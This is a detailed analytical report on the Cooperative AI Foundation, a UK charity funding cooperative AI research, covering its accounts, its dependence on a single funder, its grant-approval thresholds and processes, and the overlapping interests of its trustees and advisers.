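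The starting date also affects how the commitment relates to the $15 million pledged in 2021, which is $3.6 million more than the commitment. CAIF recorded £2.84 million in donations before 2023. That is $3.6 million at $1.27 to the pound, or $3.4 million at $1.20, which is closer to the rate in late 2022. If the four years began in 2023, the earlier donations could make up most or all of the difference. If the four years began in 2022, only the first year's £413,991 (about $0.5 million) falls outside the commitment, leaving about $3.1 million of the original pledge unaccounted for. The trustees did not reconcile the two totals in either report, and a match between rounded figures is not enough to settle the matter.

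### Income before cash, and cash above reserves

At the end of 2022 CAIF had reserves of £2.46 million but only £201,436 in the bank. Nearly all of the difference was accrued income, meaning money the charity was entitled to but had not yet received. CAIF counted it as income for 2022 under the accounting rule described earlier. The cash arrived in 2023, which is why CAIF recorded a deficit of £374,531 that year while its bank balance rose by £3.4 million.

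Since then the bank balance has been larger than the reserves. At the end of 2024 the Cooperative AI Foundation had £3,964,133 in cash and reserves of £2,720,897. It owed £1,287,982, of which £1,259,245 was "accruals and deferred income". The accounts do not split this figure between accruals (costs taken on but not yet paid) and deferred income (money received early).

Unpaid grants probably make up most of the sum. CAIF records the full cost of a grant when it makes the offer, unless the recipient still has conditions to meet. Suppose it makes a university an unconditional offer of £300,000 in December, to be paid in three equal yearly instalments. The whole £300,000 counts as spending in the first year, although the university may not have received any of it by the end of that year.

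If nearly all of the accruals were unpaid grants, CAIF paid researchers only about £0.29 million in 2023 and about £1.29 million in 2024. Payments to researchers would then have risen sharply in 2024, even though recorded grant spending fell. That conclusion would not follow if much of the accruals were deferred income. CAIF's wording does little to clarify this, because its 2023 report uses both "grant commitments" and "grant disbursals" for the same £1,811,577. "Commitments" fits the accounting rule better.

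### Lower grants and higher running costs

The recorded cost of grants fell by 43% between 2023 and 2024, from £1.81 million to £1.03 million. CAIF was not short of money, and it ended 2024 with a surplus of £636,290. Most of that surplus arose because the trustees had expected to award up to £1.57 million if they received enough good proposals, and grants came in about £0.54 million below that. In 2023, grants had gone well over the target, which the report gives as "USD £1.18 million", naming two currencies. The fall is large partly because 2023 was unusually high, and two years are too few to show a trend.

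The charity register makes the fall in grants look steeper than it was. It shows grants to institutions dropping from £1.80 million to £750,000, but this excludes the £278,142 that CAIF awarded to doctoral fellows in 2024, because the fellows count as individuals.

Staff costs more than doubled, from £165,473 to £381,545, although the average number of employees rose only from five to six. This is partly because the managing director started in November 2023, so the 2023 accounts include only about two months of that salary. Pension contributions also rose from £8,006 to £44,281. In 2023 no employee earned more than £60,000, whereas in 2024 one earned between £90,000 and £100,000.

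The accounts describe CAIF's pension scheme inconsistently. The statement of accounting policies describes it as "defined benefits", which would mean that CAIF had promised its staff particular pensions and might have to make up a shortfall. The detailed notes describe a defined contribution scheme, in which the employer owes only its regular payments. The figures fit a defined contribution scheme, so "defined benefits" is probably a drafting mistake.

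Spending on events rose from £148,313 to £249,931, even though CAIF ran fewer large events in 2024. CAIF alternates its summer school and retreat between Europe and the United States, and in 2024 both were in California, so location may explain part of the increase. Travel costs, which are listed separately, also rose from £5,416 to £22,114.

Support costs, by contrast, fell from £178,909 in 2023 to £19,806 in 2024, mostly because of exchange rates. CAIF lost £75,637 on foreign currency in 2023 and gained £38,918 in 2024. One would expect this of a charity that holds dollars and reports in pounds, since the pound rose against the dollar over 2023 and slipped over 2024. Excluding these gains and losses, support costs fell from £103,272 to £58,724, mainly because legal and professional fees fell from £49,818 to £749.

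Excluding exchange-rate effects, CAIF's non-grant spending rose by 62%, from £458,043 to £742,567. Grants fell from 77% of total spending to 59%. Much of the non-grant spending paid for the summer school, the contest and the staff who write CAIF's research, so it was not all overheads. CAIF was clearly doing more of the work itself, but the accounts don't show whether a pound spent that way helps the field more than a pound given to a university.

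### Dependence on one funder

The trustees attributed £1,948,409 of CAIF's 2023 income to Polaris Ventures. This equals the audited figure for all grants received that year and was 98.9% of CAIF's income. For 2024, the trustees gave the Polaris tranche only in dollars, rounded to the nearest $0.1 million. If it was the whole of the £2,360,012 in the audited accounts, Polaris provided 99.7% of CAIF's income that year.

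The notes for the two earlier periods list the grants received without naming a donor. The grants that the trustees attributed to this funder in 2023 and 2024 alone make up about 60% of CAIF's income since its foundation. Given its public pledge, the funder is by far the most likely source of the earlier money too, which would bring its share to 99.5%. The totals could include a small gift from another donor, but it would hardly change this share. CAIF's total income from other activities since 2021 would have paid for about a week of its work in 2024.

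If CAIF had lost its funder at the end of 2024, its reserves of £2,720,897 would have lasted about 19 months at that year's rate of spending, until roughly the end of July 2026. It could still have paid the grants it had already recorded, because the reserves are calculated after subtracting what it owes. If it had stopped making new grants and kept everything else going, the reserves would have lasted almost four years.

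Those estimates depend on how much CAIF grows, and it was planning to hire at least three more people in 2025. If its grants returned to their 2023 level and its other costs doubled, it would spend £3.2 million a year, and the same reserves would last ten months.

### A policy of three months

The trustees' policy is to hold enough money to cover at least three months of general operating costs. They put this at about £25,000 in their report on 2023 and about £150,000 a year later. The earlier figure was too low, since staff alone cost an average of about £41,000 every three months in 2023. The later figure is more realistic, though spending excluding grants averaged about £176,000 every three months in 2024.

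At the end of 2024, CAIF's reserves were about 18 times the £150,000 minimum, and the trustees described them as "way in excess" of the policy. In the 2023 report, the trustees had instead compared the minimum with the bank balance of £3.6 million, which included money that CAIF owed to others. The 2024 comparison with reserves is better, although the trustees called the reserves "cash funds".

The excess reserves are easier to defend than the reserves policy. CAIF could lose almost all of its income through one decision, whereas a charity with thousands of small donors usually loses income gradually and has time to adjust. Three months is not long to find another funder willing to give over £2 million a year. The policy also covers only operating costs, so a charity holding only the minimum would have nothing set aside for new grants. A minimum based on how long it would take to replace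 the main funder, or to close in an orderly way, would suit CAIF better.

### The money after 2024

CAIF has filed its accounts for 2025. An undated copy of its entry in the company register gives 31 December 2025 as the date of the last accounts but includes no financial figures. The accounts should show how much of the commitment CAIF received in 2025 and how much its costs grew as the team expanded.

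When the trustees approved the 2024 accounts in July 2025, they saw no material uncertainty about CAIF's ability to continue, and the auditors agreed. The auditors' conclusion covered at least the twelve months from that approval. It gives no firm assurance about the period after July 2026, when what follows the four-year commitment becomes a more pressing question.

CAIF does not appear to have announced a renewal. Its list of announcements, which runs to September 2026, does not include one, and its spring advertisement for a chief executive still cited the original $15 million. The advertisement also made the new chief executive responsible for "building a diversified funding base", which shows that the trustees wanted to depend less on one funder, but not that Macroscopic Ventures was about to leave. A funder can extend a grant without publicity, so a renewal might first become public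 in a later annual report.

CAIF has continued to act as if it expects more money. It announced a new group of doctoral fellows in February 2026 and offered its future chief executive between £90,000 and £140,000 a year. In September, when Fernández Ashman announced the appointment, the chair of the trustees, Gillian Hadfield, called it the moment for CAIF to "accelerate and scale its efforts". The trustees would be less likely to talk like this if they expected the money to run out, although they may have been counting on finding new donors.

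The Cooperative AI Foundation's joint call of June 2026 is the best sign that such donors exist. The call offers up to $10 million in total, or about £7.9 million at $1.27 to the pound. That is more than all the donations CAIF had recorded by the end of 2024 and nearly three times its reserves at that date. Unless CAIF's income has grown a great deal since then, most of the money must come from its partners.

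## Legal form and how decisions are made

CAIF's trustees make the largest decisions and leave the rest to the staff, under a written rule called the scheme of delegation. Sometime between June 2024 and July 2025, the threshold at which a grant needs the trustees' approval fell from £200,000 to £50,000. Under the lower threshold, grants making up nearly all the money CAIF awarded in 2023 would have needed their approval.

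### From company to charity

The founders incorporated CAIF as a company on 30 June 2021. On 17 November 2022 its members amended the articles of association, which contain the company's purposes and internal rules. This took a special resolution, which needs a majority of at least 75%. According to the Charity Commission's *Governing document COOPERATIVE AI FOUNDATION*, Companies House registered the new articles on 7 December. The Commission registered CAIF as a charity on 12 December.

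In England and Wales, a charity's purposes must all be charitable in law and benefit the public. Improving AI is not on the statutory list of charitable purposes, but advancing education and advancing health are, and CAIF's objects refer to both. The timing suggests that the founders rewrote the articles to register CAIF as a charity. CAIF had already announced its first two grants before it was registered.

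Registration requires the trustees to publish an annual report and accounts. CAIF also needed an audit for 2024 because its income was above £1 million. The trustees approved the 2024 accounts on 29 July 2025 and the auditors signed their report on 10 August, well within the ten months that charities have to file.

The annual report must also explain how the charity's work benefits the public. In their reports for 2023 and 2024, the Cooperative AI Foundation's trustees wrote that all their goals directly served education and research, and that building the field laid the foundations for protecting public safety. Trustees should also state whether they have taken account of the Commission's guidance on public benefit, but CAIF's trustees left this out of both reports. The omission is minor, since they described the charity's activities in some detail.

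They were also careless about the governing document. They wrote in the report on 2023 that a trust deed had set up the charity, and in the next year's report that a memorandum of association had. Both reports describe the trustees as "elected and co-opted under the terms of the Trust deed". The Commission's register lists a memorandum and articles, as one would expect for a company, so the mention of a trust deed is almost certainly left over from a template. The rules for appointing trustees should be in the articles.

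The Charity Commission's register lists ten policies for CAIF, including two on conflicts of interest, but does not give their contents. It also shows that the tax authority has not recognised CAIF for Gift Aid, a scheme that lets a charity claim 25p from the government for every pound a British taxpayer gives. CAIF loses very little from this because its main funder is Swiss.

### Who approves a grant

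Under the scheme of delegation, the trustees set the overall strategy, appoint the executives and fix their pay, approve the main policies, and decide on spending above £200,000. The executives do the rest, including setting other employees' salaries. For grants, a Grantmaking Committee that includes outside advisers recommends whether to accept or reject each application. The trustees make the final decision on large grants and the executives on small ones.

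In the Cooperative AI Foundation's report on 2023, which the trustees approved in June 2024, a grant was large if it exceeded £200,000. In the next report the figure was £50,000. The change affects only grants between the two figures:

| Grant | Who decides, 2023 report | Who decides, 2024 report |
|---|---|---|
| £40,000 | executives | executives |
| £120,000 | executives | trustees |
| £300,000 | trustees | trustees |

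Many of CAIF's grants fall in that range. *Research Grants 2025*, CAIF's call for proposals, puts the median size of its past grants at close to £150,000. The new threshold therefore moves the decision on a typical grant from the executives to the trustees.

The accounts for 2023 list nine awards, which can be sorted by the same rule.

| Recipient in 2023 | Award | Over £200,000? | Over £50,000? |
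|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford University | £392,695 | yes | yes |
| Carnegie Mellon University | £308,855 | yes | yes |
| Harvard College | £293,158 | yes | yes |
| Cornell University | £194,277 | no | yes |
| University of California | £176,713 | no | yes |
| University of Washington | £176,713 | no | yes |
| University of Bonn | £149,122 | no | yes |
| Massachusetts Institute of Technology | £110,044 | no | yes |
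| Akbir Khan | £10,000 | no | no |

Three of the awards exceed £200,000 and eight exceed £50,000. The trustees would have decided on 55% of the money under the old threshold and more than 99% under the new one. Under the new threshold, the executives would have decided only on Khan's £10,000 award for the project at University College London.

The table counts recipients, though, and the trustees presumably vote on projects. The Cooperative AI Foundation's list of grants shows that the Harvard money paid for two projects, one on agents that commit to a strategy to encourage others to cooperate and one on combining the preferences of a group. At the accounts' exchange rate, these were worth about £110,000 and £183,000, both below £200,000. The equal sums for California and Washington are two halves of one $450,000 project on how language models negotiate, worth about £353,000. If awards are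 counted by project, three still exceed £200,000 and eight exceed £50,000, but the joint project takes Harvard's place among the largest.

The £308,855 for Carnegie Mellon is probably a later part of the $500,000 grant that CAIF announced in 2021, not a new award. The list has no other grant to the university, and the £241,779 of grants in CAIF's first accounts is too small to include all of the $500,000. CAIF's accounting policy would put the later part in 2023 if the university had to meet some condition first. However, the trustees described the whole year's total as new approvals.

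Cornell's figure of £194,277 is also odd, because at the accounts' exchange rate it is exactly twice the $123,682 on the website. The website may show only half of a two-year grant, or someone may have counted the grant twice. Even the smaller sum would be above £50,000.

This shows who had the authority to decide, but not who made the decisions in practice. The trustees may well have discussed smaller grants in 2023, and that year CAIF designed a process with reviews timed to fit their meetings.

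The trustees gave no reason for lowering the threshold. The most likely reason is that CAIF was moving the power to recommend grants from outside advisers to its own staff. If the executives could also approve a £150,000 grant that the staff had recommended, nobody outside the staff would have to agree to it. The £50,000 threshold means that the trustees must approve a grant of that size. This adds little work for them as long as CAIF makes only a handful of grants a year.

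The threshold for other spending stayed at £200,000. The executives can therefore sign a £150,000 event contract without the trustees' approval, but they need that approval to award a £60,000 research grant. The trustees still help set the budget that covers both.

The 2024 accounts list eight items. The largest grants to institutions went to the University of Michigan (£276,001, for measuring how cooperative competing AI agents are), the University of Washington (£233,416) and Harvard (£169,401). MATS Research, which runs a programme for early-career researchers, received £54,544, just enough to need the trustees' approval under the new threshold. Three small items total less than £17,000. The last item, £278,142 for doctoral fellowships, exceeds both thresholds if counted as a single programme. It comes to about £35,000 for each of the eight fully funded fellows, so the executives could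 approve it if each fellowship counts as a separate grant.

### From two directors to a chief executive

In 2022 Lewis Hammond was acting executive director and Angela Bradbury was chief operating officer. Bradbury left in mid-2023. The trustees' report for 2023 gives the month as May, while the Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) accounts for 2022 give her resignation date as 16 June, perhaps because one is her last working day and the other the formal date. According to Companies House, she remained company secretary, the officer responsible for the company's official records, until 30 November 2023. Michelle Virgo, CAIF's people and operations manager, had also become company secretary in September, so they both held the office for two months.

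The trustees used the vacancy to reorganise. D. Norman joined as managing director in November 2023, and Hammond became research director. As joint leaders, they worked with the trustees on priorities and the budget, oversaw activities, finances and risk, and represented the charity in public. Neither annual report explains how they divided these tasks or what happened if they disagreed about a grant they could decide themselves.

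This arrangement lasted until 2026. That spring, the trustees advertised for a chief executive with overall responsibility for CAIF's effectiveness, its use of resources and its compliance with charity law. The chief executive would manage an executive team and report to the board on performance, finances and key risks. A recruitment firm screened the applications, then candidates presented their vision for CAIF to individual trustees and finally met the full board. This matches the scheme of delegation, which allows only the trustees to appoint executives.

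CAIF said in the advertisement that it wanted a new vision because AI had advanced faster than its founders expected, but it did not say why it wanted one leader instead of two. Having a single head makes it clearer whom the board should hold responsible. When Fernández Ashman announced Goebelbecker's appointment in September, Hammond was staying on as research director.

In November 2026 the Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) listed nine staff on its website, but no managing director or chief executive. Norman has apparently left, though CAIF does not seem to have announced it. Goebelbecker was due to start in October, so the page was probably out of date. CAIF has not published a new scheme of delegation, and it is not yet clear whether the chief executive will decide on smaller grants alone or with the rest of the executive team.

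### No induction for trustees

In their report on 2023, the trustees wrote that CAIF had no process for inducting and training trustees, because its five founders still led it. They hoped to recruit new board members in 2024 and promised to have an induction ready before anyone started. Nobody joined that year, and the trustees made the same promise for 2025 in their next report.

When the trustees approved that report on 29 July 2025, two new trustees had already started, Audrey Tang on 15 May and Jesse Clifton on 6 June. Either CAIF had an induction by then but had not updated the text, or the trustees had missed their own deadline. An induction matters because a new trustee is legally responsible for the charity from the first day, and a distinguished researcher may know very little about charity accounts.

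### Why so few grants in 2024

CAIF overhauled its grant process at the end of 2023. The new process would have four deadlines a year, and applications would go through an internal review, an external review and the Grantmaking Committee before the final decision. CAIF wanted to decide quickly and let applicants try again within the year. The new process led to only three awards in 2024, a success rate of less than 1%.

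Those three were almost certainly the grants to Michigan, Washington and Harvard. They add up to $854,705 on CAIF's website, which at $1.30 to the pound matches the £657,000 total in the trustees' report. The total in the accounts is £678,818 because the pound was worth slightly less at the exchange rates used there.

In December 2024 Tilli, who then managed CAIF's grants, published a review, *Updates to the CAIF Grant Program in 2025*. A large majority of the proposals were outside CAIF's scope, which she attributed to CAIF's failure to explain what it wanted. CAIF accepted three proposals, one after a revision and two with conditions, and the awards used less than half of the grant budget. Several applicants whom CAIF had encouraged to reapply never did.

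Tilli was also unhappy with how CAIF made its decisions. CAIF had put outside researchers on the Grantmaking Committee for their expertise and to avoid concentrating power. But CAIF's grants were not their main job, and their attention varied. The committee's members changed between rounds, so they had little chance to learn from earlier decisions, and nobody was directly accountable for the result. From the third round, after feedback from the trustees, the committee also checked which proposals should go to external review. This gave the committee more oversight of the early stages but added about a week to the process.

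Generosity towards applicants caused problems. The staff wrote detailed feedback for many unsuccessful applicants, and some took it as encouragement and resubmitted proposals that had hardly any chance. Reviewers also passed doubtful cases on to the next stage, where more people had to read them.

### The two-stage process

For 2025, CAIF listed specific research areas and required applicants to choose at least one. Applicants first submitted a proposal of up to two pages. CAIF then invited a few of them to write a full proposal, gave them feedback, and let them revise it before the final decision. It planned two rounds a year instead of four. A new track for early-career researchers offered up to £100,000 for projects of up to a year.

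The staff now make the final recommendations. Advisers see these and the shortlist, and can make independent recommendations. The trustees' report of July 2025 still describes a committee that makes recommendations to the trustees, in the same words as the year before. Probably nobody had updated the wording, though both descriptions could be accurate if the committee now consists mainly of staff. CAIF's advisers can apply for grants themselves, and outside reviewers then play an important part in the assessment.

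Tilli accepted that quicker early decisions would sometimes reject a good proposal. For example, a careful first reading of every application might take 500 hours and find five that deserve funding. A quicker reading might take 300 hours, about the 40% saving she expected, but miss one good proposal in ten. CAIF would then lose half a good proposal on average, but it would gain overall if the 200 hours saved were enough to help one applicant fix a promising but flawed proposal. This seems sensible after a year in which every successful proposal needed changes. But it depends on her belief that exceptional proposals are easy to spot, which is hard to check because a funder rarely learns what became of the proposals it rejected.

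The number of grants improved in the early 2025 results. The Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) seems to have made at least seven by late July. Three were on its website: £74,344 to the Center on Long-Term Risk, to study whether AI agents develop goals such as spite; 639,830 Swedish kronor to Uppsala; and 373,000 kronor to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, to study the risks that interacting AI agents pose to international security. CAIF had not yet published the other four. Some of the seven may have begun as 2024 applications that needed revision, and the Stockholm study may not have come through the call. CAIF did not give the number of applications, so the success rate cannot be compared with 2024's.

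The three published awards are much smaller than those of 2024. The one to Uppsala is almost exactly at the threshold above which the trustees must approve an award. It is worth £49,218 at 13 kronor to the pound, which the executives can approve themselves, but £51,186 at 12.5, which is over the threshold. It was the first award in the early-career track, and its recipient, Sophia Hatz, is an associate professor. CAIF had expected most applicants to be within two or three years of their doctorate but had left room for slightly more senior people.

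The planned second round of 2025 does not appear to have taken place. In November 2026 CAIF's website still gave 18 January 2025 as the deadline for its research grants, and its next listed call for research projects was the joint one of June 2026. CAIF and its partners have not explained who makes the final decision in that call.

The doctoral fellowships have drawn more applicants each year. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Announcing the 2026 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows* reports 240 applications for 14 places, a success rate of about 6%, down from 11% in the first year. The announcement gives the increase in applications as 35%, but the trustees had reported 150 applications for the first year, which would make the increase 60%.

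Moving decisions to the staff was supposed to provide continuity, but the staff have also changed. By November 2026 Tilli had moved to Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, and CAIF listed her as an affiliate. Rebecca Eddington, the grants and events officer who had helped her compile the lists of awards, was no longer on the team page, and none of the nine people listed there had "grants" in their job title.

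## Trustees and advisers

CAIF kept the same five trustees from its founding until March 2025. By May 2026, three of them had left, three new people had joined, and the board had a different chair. CAIF also lists seven researchers as advisers. They have no legal responsibility for the charity, though several have had close ties to it from the start.

### The founding board

The Cooperative AI Foundation named its prospective trustees on the 2021 launch page but did not give their posts. These were:

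- Allan Dafoe, president of GovAI, the research centre he had founded at Oxford. He moved to DeepMind at about this time, and chaired CAIF's board until May 2025.
- Eric Horvitz, chief scientific officer of Microsoft.
- Gillian Hadfield, a law professor at the University of Toronto.
- Dario Amodei, who was starting Anthropic. He had been vice president of research at OpenAI, where he led the work on the language models GPT-2 and GPT-3, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Dario Amodei*.
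- Ruairi Donnelly, co-founder of the funder and president of its board.

Dafoe, Horvitz and Hadfield, a majority of the board, had co-written the *Nature* commentary in support of the new field before they took charge of a charity to fund it.

### Changes in 2025 and after

| Date | Change | Trustees afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March 2025 | Amodei left | 4 |
| 15 May 2025 | Hadfield succeeded Dafoe as chair (he remained a trustee); Audrey Tang joined | 5 |
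| 6 June 2025 | Donnelly left; Jesse Clifton joined | 5 |
| 2 October 2025 | Thore Graepel joined | 6 |
| Probably between mid-October 2025 and early May 2026 | Horvitz left | 5 |

Tang, whom the public registers list as Feng Tang, was Taiwan's first digital minister and is now its cyber ambassador. As minister, Tang helped build Join, a government website where citizens take part in making policy. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Audrey Tang Joins Board of Trustees* credits the site with better access to tax software and revised rules on cancer treatment, and describes the appointment as a chance to broaden the social impact of CAIF's research. In their report on 2024, the trustees had said that they wanted a wider range of experience on the board and that the foundation planned to look for a role in using AI to strengthen democratic participation, which is Tang's field.

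In 2022 Clifton was working for both CAIF and the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), and an undated CLR staff page lists him as CLR's executive director. By autumn 2025 he was a grantmaking officer at Macroscopic Ventures, CAIF's main funder.

Graepel co-wrote both the 2020 paper and the *Nature* commentary. He contributed to AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, and later worked at Altos Labs, a company that studies how to rejuvenate cells. By the time he joined the board, he had returned to Google DeepMind to lead a team working on what might follow artificial general intelligence, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Thore Graepel Joins Board of Trustees*. Five of the nine organisers of the 2020 workshop, including Graepel, have been trustees. Two more, Kate Larson and Vincent Conitzer, are advisers.

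Horvitz, in the last row of the table, has almost certainly left. CAIF's website lists him, but the charity register does not. The website copy is from 27 May 2026, and the register copy, from OpenCharities, is from earlier that month. However, the website advertises a fellowship with a deadline of 16 November 2025 and has nothing clearly later, so it is evidence about autumn 2025 rather than May 2026. Trustees are also required to keep the register up to date, according to a notice in *Trustees The Co-Mission Initiative Trust*, the Charity Commission's entry for an unrelated charity.

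Horvitz most likely left between mid-October 2025 and early May 2026. Endole still listed him as a director in early November 2025. CAIF had reported each of that year's five arrivals and departures to Companies House within 12 days, so a resignation before mid-October would probably have appeared by then.

There is no sign of a further change since May 2026. Hadfield was still chair on 8 September, when CAIF announced its chief executive, and CAIF's blog had no news of another trustee by then. The blog is better evidence about arrivals than about departures, because it has posts welcoming Tang and Graepel but none about Clifton's arrival or about anyone leaving. Another resignation could easily have gone unannounced.

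### The advisers

CAIF had no official advisers in its first years. In their report on 2023, the trustees described an "informal circle" of advisers, which they had expanded through conversations around that summer's retreat for senior researchers. They expected some of these people to take on official roles in 2024. By autumn 2025, CAIF listed seven advisers on its website.

| Adviser | Post in autumn 2025 | Co-wrote the 2020 paper |
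|---|---|---|
| Joel Leibo | Research scientist, Google DeepMind | yes |
| Edward Hughes | Staff research engineer, Google DeepMind | yes |
| Kate Larson | Professor, University of Waterloo | yes |
| Natasha Jaques | Assistant professor, University of Washington; senior research scientist, Google DeepMind | no |
| Noam Brown | Researcher, OpenAI | no |
| Jakob Foerster | Associate professor, University of Oxford | no |
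| Vincent Conitzer | Professor, Carnegie Mellon University and University of Oxford | no |

Of the eight people who wrote the paper, Dafoe and Graepel are trustees of the foundation, and Leibo, Hughes and Larson are advisers. The other three, Yoram Bachrach, Tantum Collins and Kevin McKee, are not listed as either.

The advisers' main recorded task is to comment on the staff's grant recommendations. The trustees also hoped that advisers would help other funders find the most promising work in the field.

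Advisers do not carry the legal duties of trustees. If CAIF spent money on a project outside its charitable objects, the Charity Commission would hold the trustees to account, and in a serious enough case they might have to repay the money themselves. An adviser who had recommended the project would not be liable merely for the advice. Advisers also have no vote on the board. Neither public register lists them, so people outside CAIF cannot easily tell when each one started.

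### Where they work

The next table counts both groups by main employer. It lists Jaques and Graepel under Google DeepMind, although Graepel also holds a chair at University College London.

| Employer | Trustees at launch, May 2021 | Trustees, May 2026 | Advisers, autumn 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Other AI companies | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Universities and research centres | 2 | 1 | 3 |
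| The funder | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Government | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The first column lists Dafoe under GovAI. If he had already moved to DeepMind by May 2021, three of the five trustees worked for AI companies at the launch, and the number has since fallen to two. But those three would have come from three competing companies, whereas the two who remain both work for Google DeepMind. Trustees from rival companies are each likely to notice if a decision favours another's employer, so CAIF lost a rough check on its decisions when Amodei and Horvitz left.

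CAIF had no advisers in 2021. Of the seven people who later became advisers, at least three (Leibo, Hughes and Larson) had posts at DeepMind when the paper came out. Larson also worked at Waterloo. Conitzer was then at Duke University, and Foerster was about to start his laboratory at Oxford.

Hadfield has also moved to Johns Hopkins University, where she is a professor of government and policy and has a research post in computer science.

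### Overlapping interests

Many of these people have an interest in CAIF's decisions through an employer, an investment or a laboratory. This could give them a reason to favour one decision over another, but it is not evidence of improper influence. The public records contain nothing about whether anybody acted on such a reason.

The trustees employed by AI companies are the most visible case. One example is CAIF's 2024 additions to the European Union's code of practice for companies that develop the most capable general-purpose models. Three of CAIF's five trustees at the time worked for Microsoft, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. CAIF was asking for those companies to assess more risks, which does not look like a favour to them.

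CAIF's $10 million funding call of June 2026 presents a more direct potential conflict of interest, because Google DeepMind is one of the partners. If Dafoe and Graepel stood aside from a decision about the call, three trustees would remain. If Clifton also stood aside because his employer provides most of CAIF's money, only Hadfield and Tang would be left. There is no published information on whether anyone stood aside, or whether two trustees would be enough for a valid decision under CAIF's articles.

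Someone from the funder's side has apparently been on the board throughout. Clifton joined on the day Donnelly left, but no public document reserves a seat for the funder. The overlap matters most when the funder decides whether to renew its four-year commitment, which was due to end in 2025 or 2026. A grantmaking officer at the funder might then have to advise his employer on whether to keep funding a charity that he also helps to run. Charity lawyers call this a conflict of loyalty, because the trustee has duties to two organisations even though he gains nothing personally. It is not public whether Clifton handles CAIF's grant at Macroscopic Ventures.

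Amodei's connection was less direct. He helped govern CAIF while running Anthropic, a company in which CAIF's main funder had invested. The funder, under its original name, took part in Anthropic's first two large funding rounds, which raised $124 million and $580 million from a group of investors, according to the EA Forum. This overlap could matter if, for example, CAIF received a proposal to test whether Anthropic's models collude. But the link is fairly remote, and none of the grants in the accounts for 2023 and 2024 went to Anthropic, Microsoft or Google.

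Grants to the advisers' own laboratories are easier to check, and the evidence differs a good deal from one adviser to the next:

- Conitzer's laboratory at Carnegie Mellon received CAIF's first major grant. One of his doctoral students there, Emanuel Tewolde, later won a CAIF fellowship, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Announcing the 2025 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows*.
- Foerster's laboratory at Oxford benefited from the second grant, and CAIF names him as one of its recipients.
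- The University of Washington, where Jaques works, received money in both 2023 and 2024. The accounts do not name a laboratory. Max Kleiman-Weiner, who is not an adviser, also has a CAIF grant at that university, so the payments are no proof that Jaques received any of the money.
- Neither set of accounts lists a grant to Larson's university or to the companies that employ Leibo, Hughes and Brown.

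Conitzer and Foerster received their grants years before CAIF had official advisers, so they cannot have won them through that role. It seems more likely that CAIF funded two prominent researchers and later asked them for advice. A milder worry is that people CAIF has already funded now help to judge their competitors' proposals. Tewolde's fellowship is different, because CAIF chose that group of fellows in late 2024, by which time it expected to have advisers in place. But Tewolde, as a student in a laboratory devoted to cooperative AI, would have been a strong candidate anyway.

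### Expertise and independence

The main argument for having such people is that they know the field. Few researchers can tell whether a new way of training agents to bargain is a real advance, and in a field this small, many of them either work for an AI company or have already received a grant. A board of complete outsiders would have to rely on the staff's judgment.

The other attraction is access to the leading AI laboratories. CAIF says it aims, among other things, to get ideas from cooperative AI into their work, which is presumably easier with a trustee or an adviser inside one. CAIF ran its 2023 contest with Google DeepMind and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and the 2026 call followed. This is decent evidence that CAIF and Google DeepMind work well together, but it does little to show that the relationship depends on the trustees, since Google DeepMind employs many other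 people who work on the subject and might have taken part anyway.

An AI company's employee on the board can bring useful knowledge but may have reasons not to share it. CAIF is supposed to fund work that would not otherwise happen. Suppose an AI company is planning to spend £200,000 on a simulated market for testing trading agents, and a university asks CAIF for the same sum to build one. If CAIF pays, the company may be able to drop its plan and use the university's version. CAIF would have saved the company £200,000 and added little beyond making the tool public. A trustee who works for the company may be the only person in the meeting who knows about the plan, but the plan could well be confidential, and the company would gain from the trustee's silence.

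Experts may not need a vote to be useful. CAIF could ask a Google DeepMind researcher to explain a proposal and then leave the decision to trustees with no stake in it, which is roughly how advisers are meant to work. But senior people may give a charity more time and attention if they are responsible for it. CAIF had trouble with this in 2024, when the outside researchers on its Grantmaking Committee had other jobs and their attention varied.

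Trustees' attachment to their own ideas is harder to guard against than their ties to an employer. The board may one day have to consider whether making AI systems better at cooperating does more harm than good, or whether the field still needs its own charity. Two of the five trustees wrote the paper that proposed the field, and a third, Hadfield, co-wrote the commentary that promoted it. People seldom conclude that the field they founded was a mistake, and a policy on declaring financial interests doesn't address this. In the trustees' favour, CAIF has already shifted its emphasis under them from encouraging cooperation to controlling it.

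CAIF's circle was once small but has widened, judging by its seminars. CAIF's list shows eight speakers from January to May 2022, five of whom (Hadfield, Clifton, Conitzer, Hughes and Leibo) were or later became trustees or advisers. The same list has 15 seminars between June 2025 and November 2026, and none of the speakers is a trustee or an adviser. Several are CAIF employees and two work for Google DeepMind, but most come from universities with no one on either body. The staff now hear from many more people than they used to, though this does not make the board more independent.

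### Safeguards on record

CAIF's trustees received no pay or other benefits and claimed no expenses in 2023 or 2024. Because they have no CAIF salary to lose, it is easier for them to resign or vote to close a programme. They still have the interests described above, which come from their other jobs.

The Charity Commission lists two CAIF policies on conflicts of interest on its register, but their texts are not public. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether a trustee with a conflict must leave the room or may stay and speak, or whether the rules cover advisers. At a minimum, the law requires company directors to tell the rest of the board if they have an interest in a proposed transaction, and charity trustees to act in the charity's interests rather than those of an employer or funder.

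CAIF's accounts for 2023 and 2024 report no related-party transactions. A related party is, roughly, a person who controls or helps to run the charity, such as a trustee, or a body that such a person controls. A payment to a trustee's consultancy, for example, should be reported as a related-party transaction. The auditors checked whether the accounts disclosed all such transactions, so the accounts are good evidence that CAIF did not pay its trustees' businesses in those years.

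The related-party note reveals much less about the overlaps likely to worry people. Microsoft does not become a related party just because a trustee works there, and a grant to an adviser's laboratory would not normally count, because an adviser is not a trustee. The funder is a borderline case. It provided almost all of CAIF's income in both years, while its co-founder Donnelly was a CAIF trustee, but the note does not list its payments. That could be correct, since one board member does not usually control an association. But the accounts do not explain how CAIF applied the definition to its funder, and a sentence on Donnelly's two roles would have been more informative than just stating that there was nothing to report.
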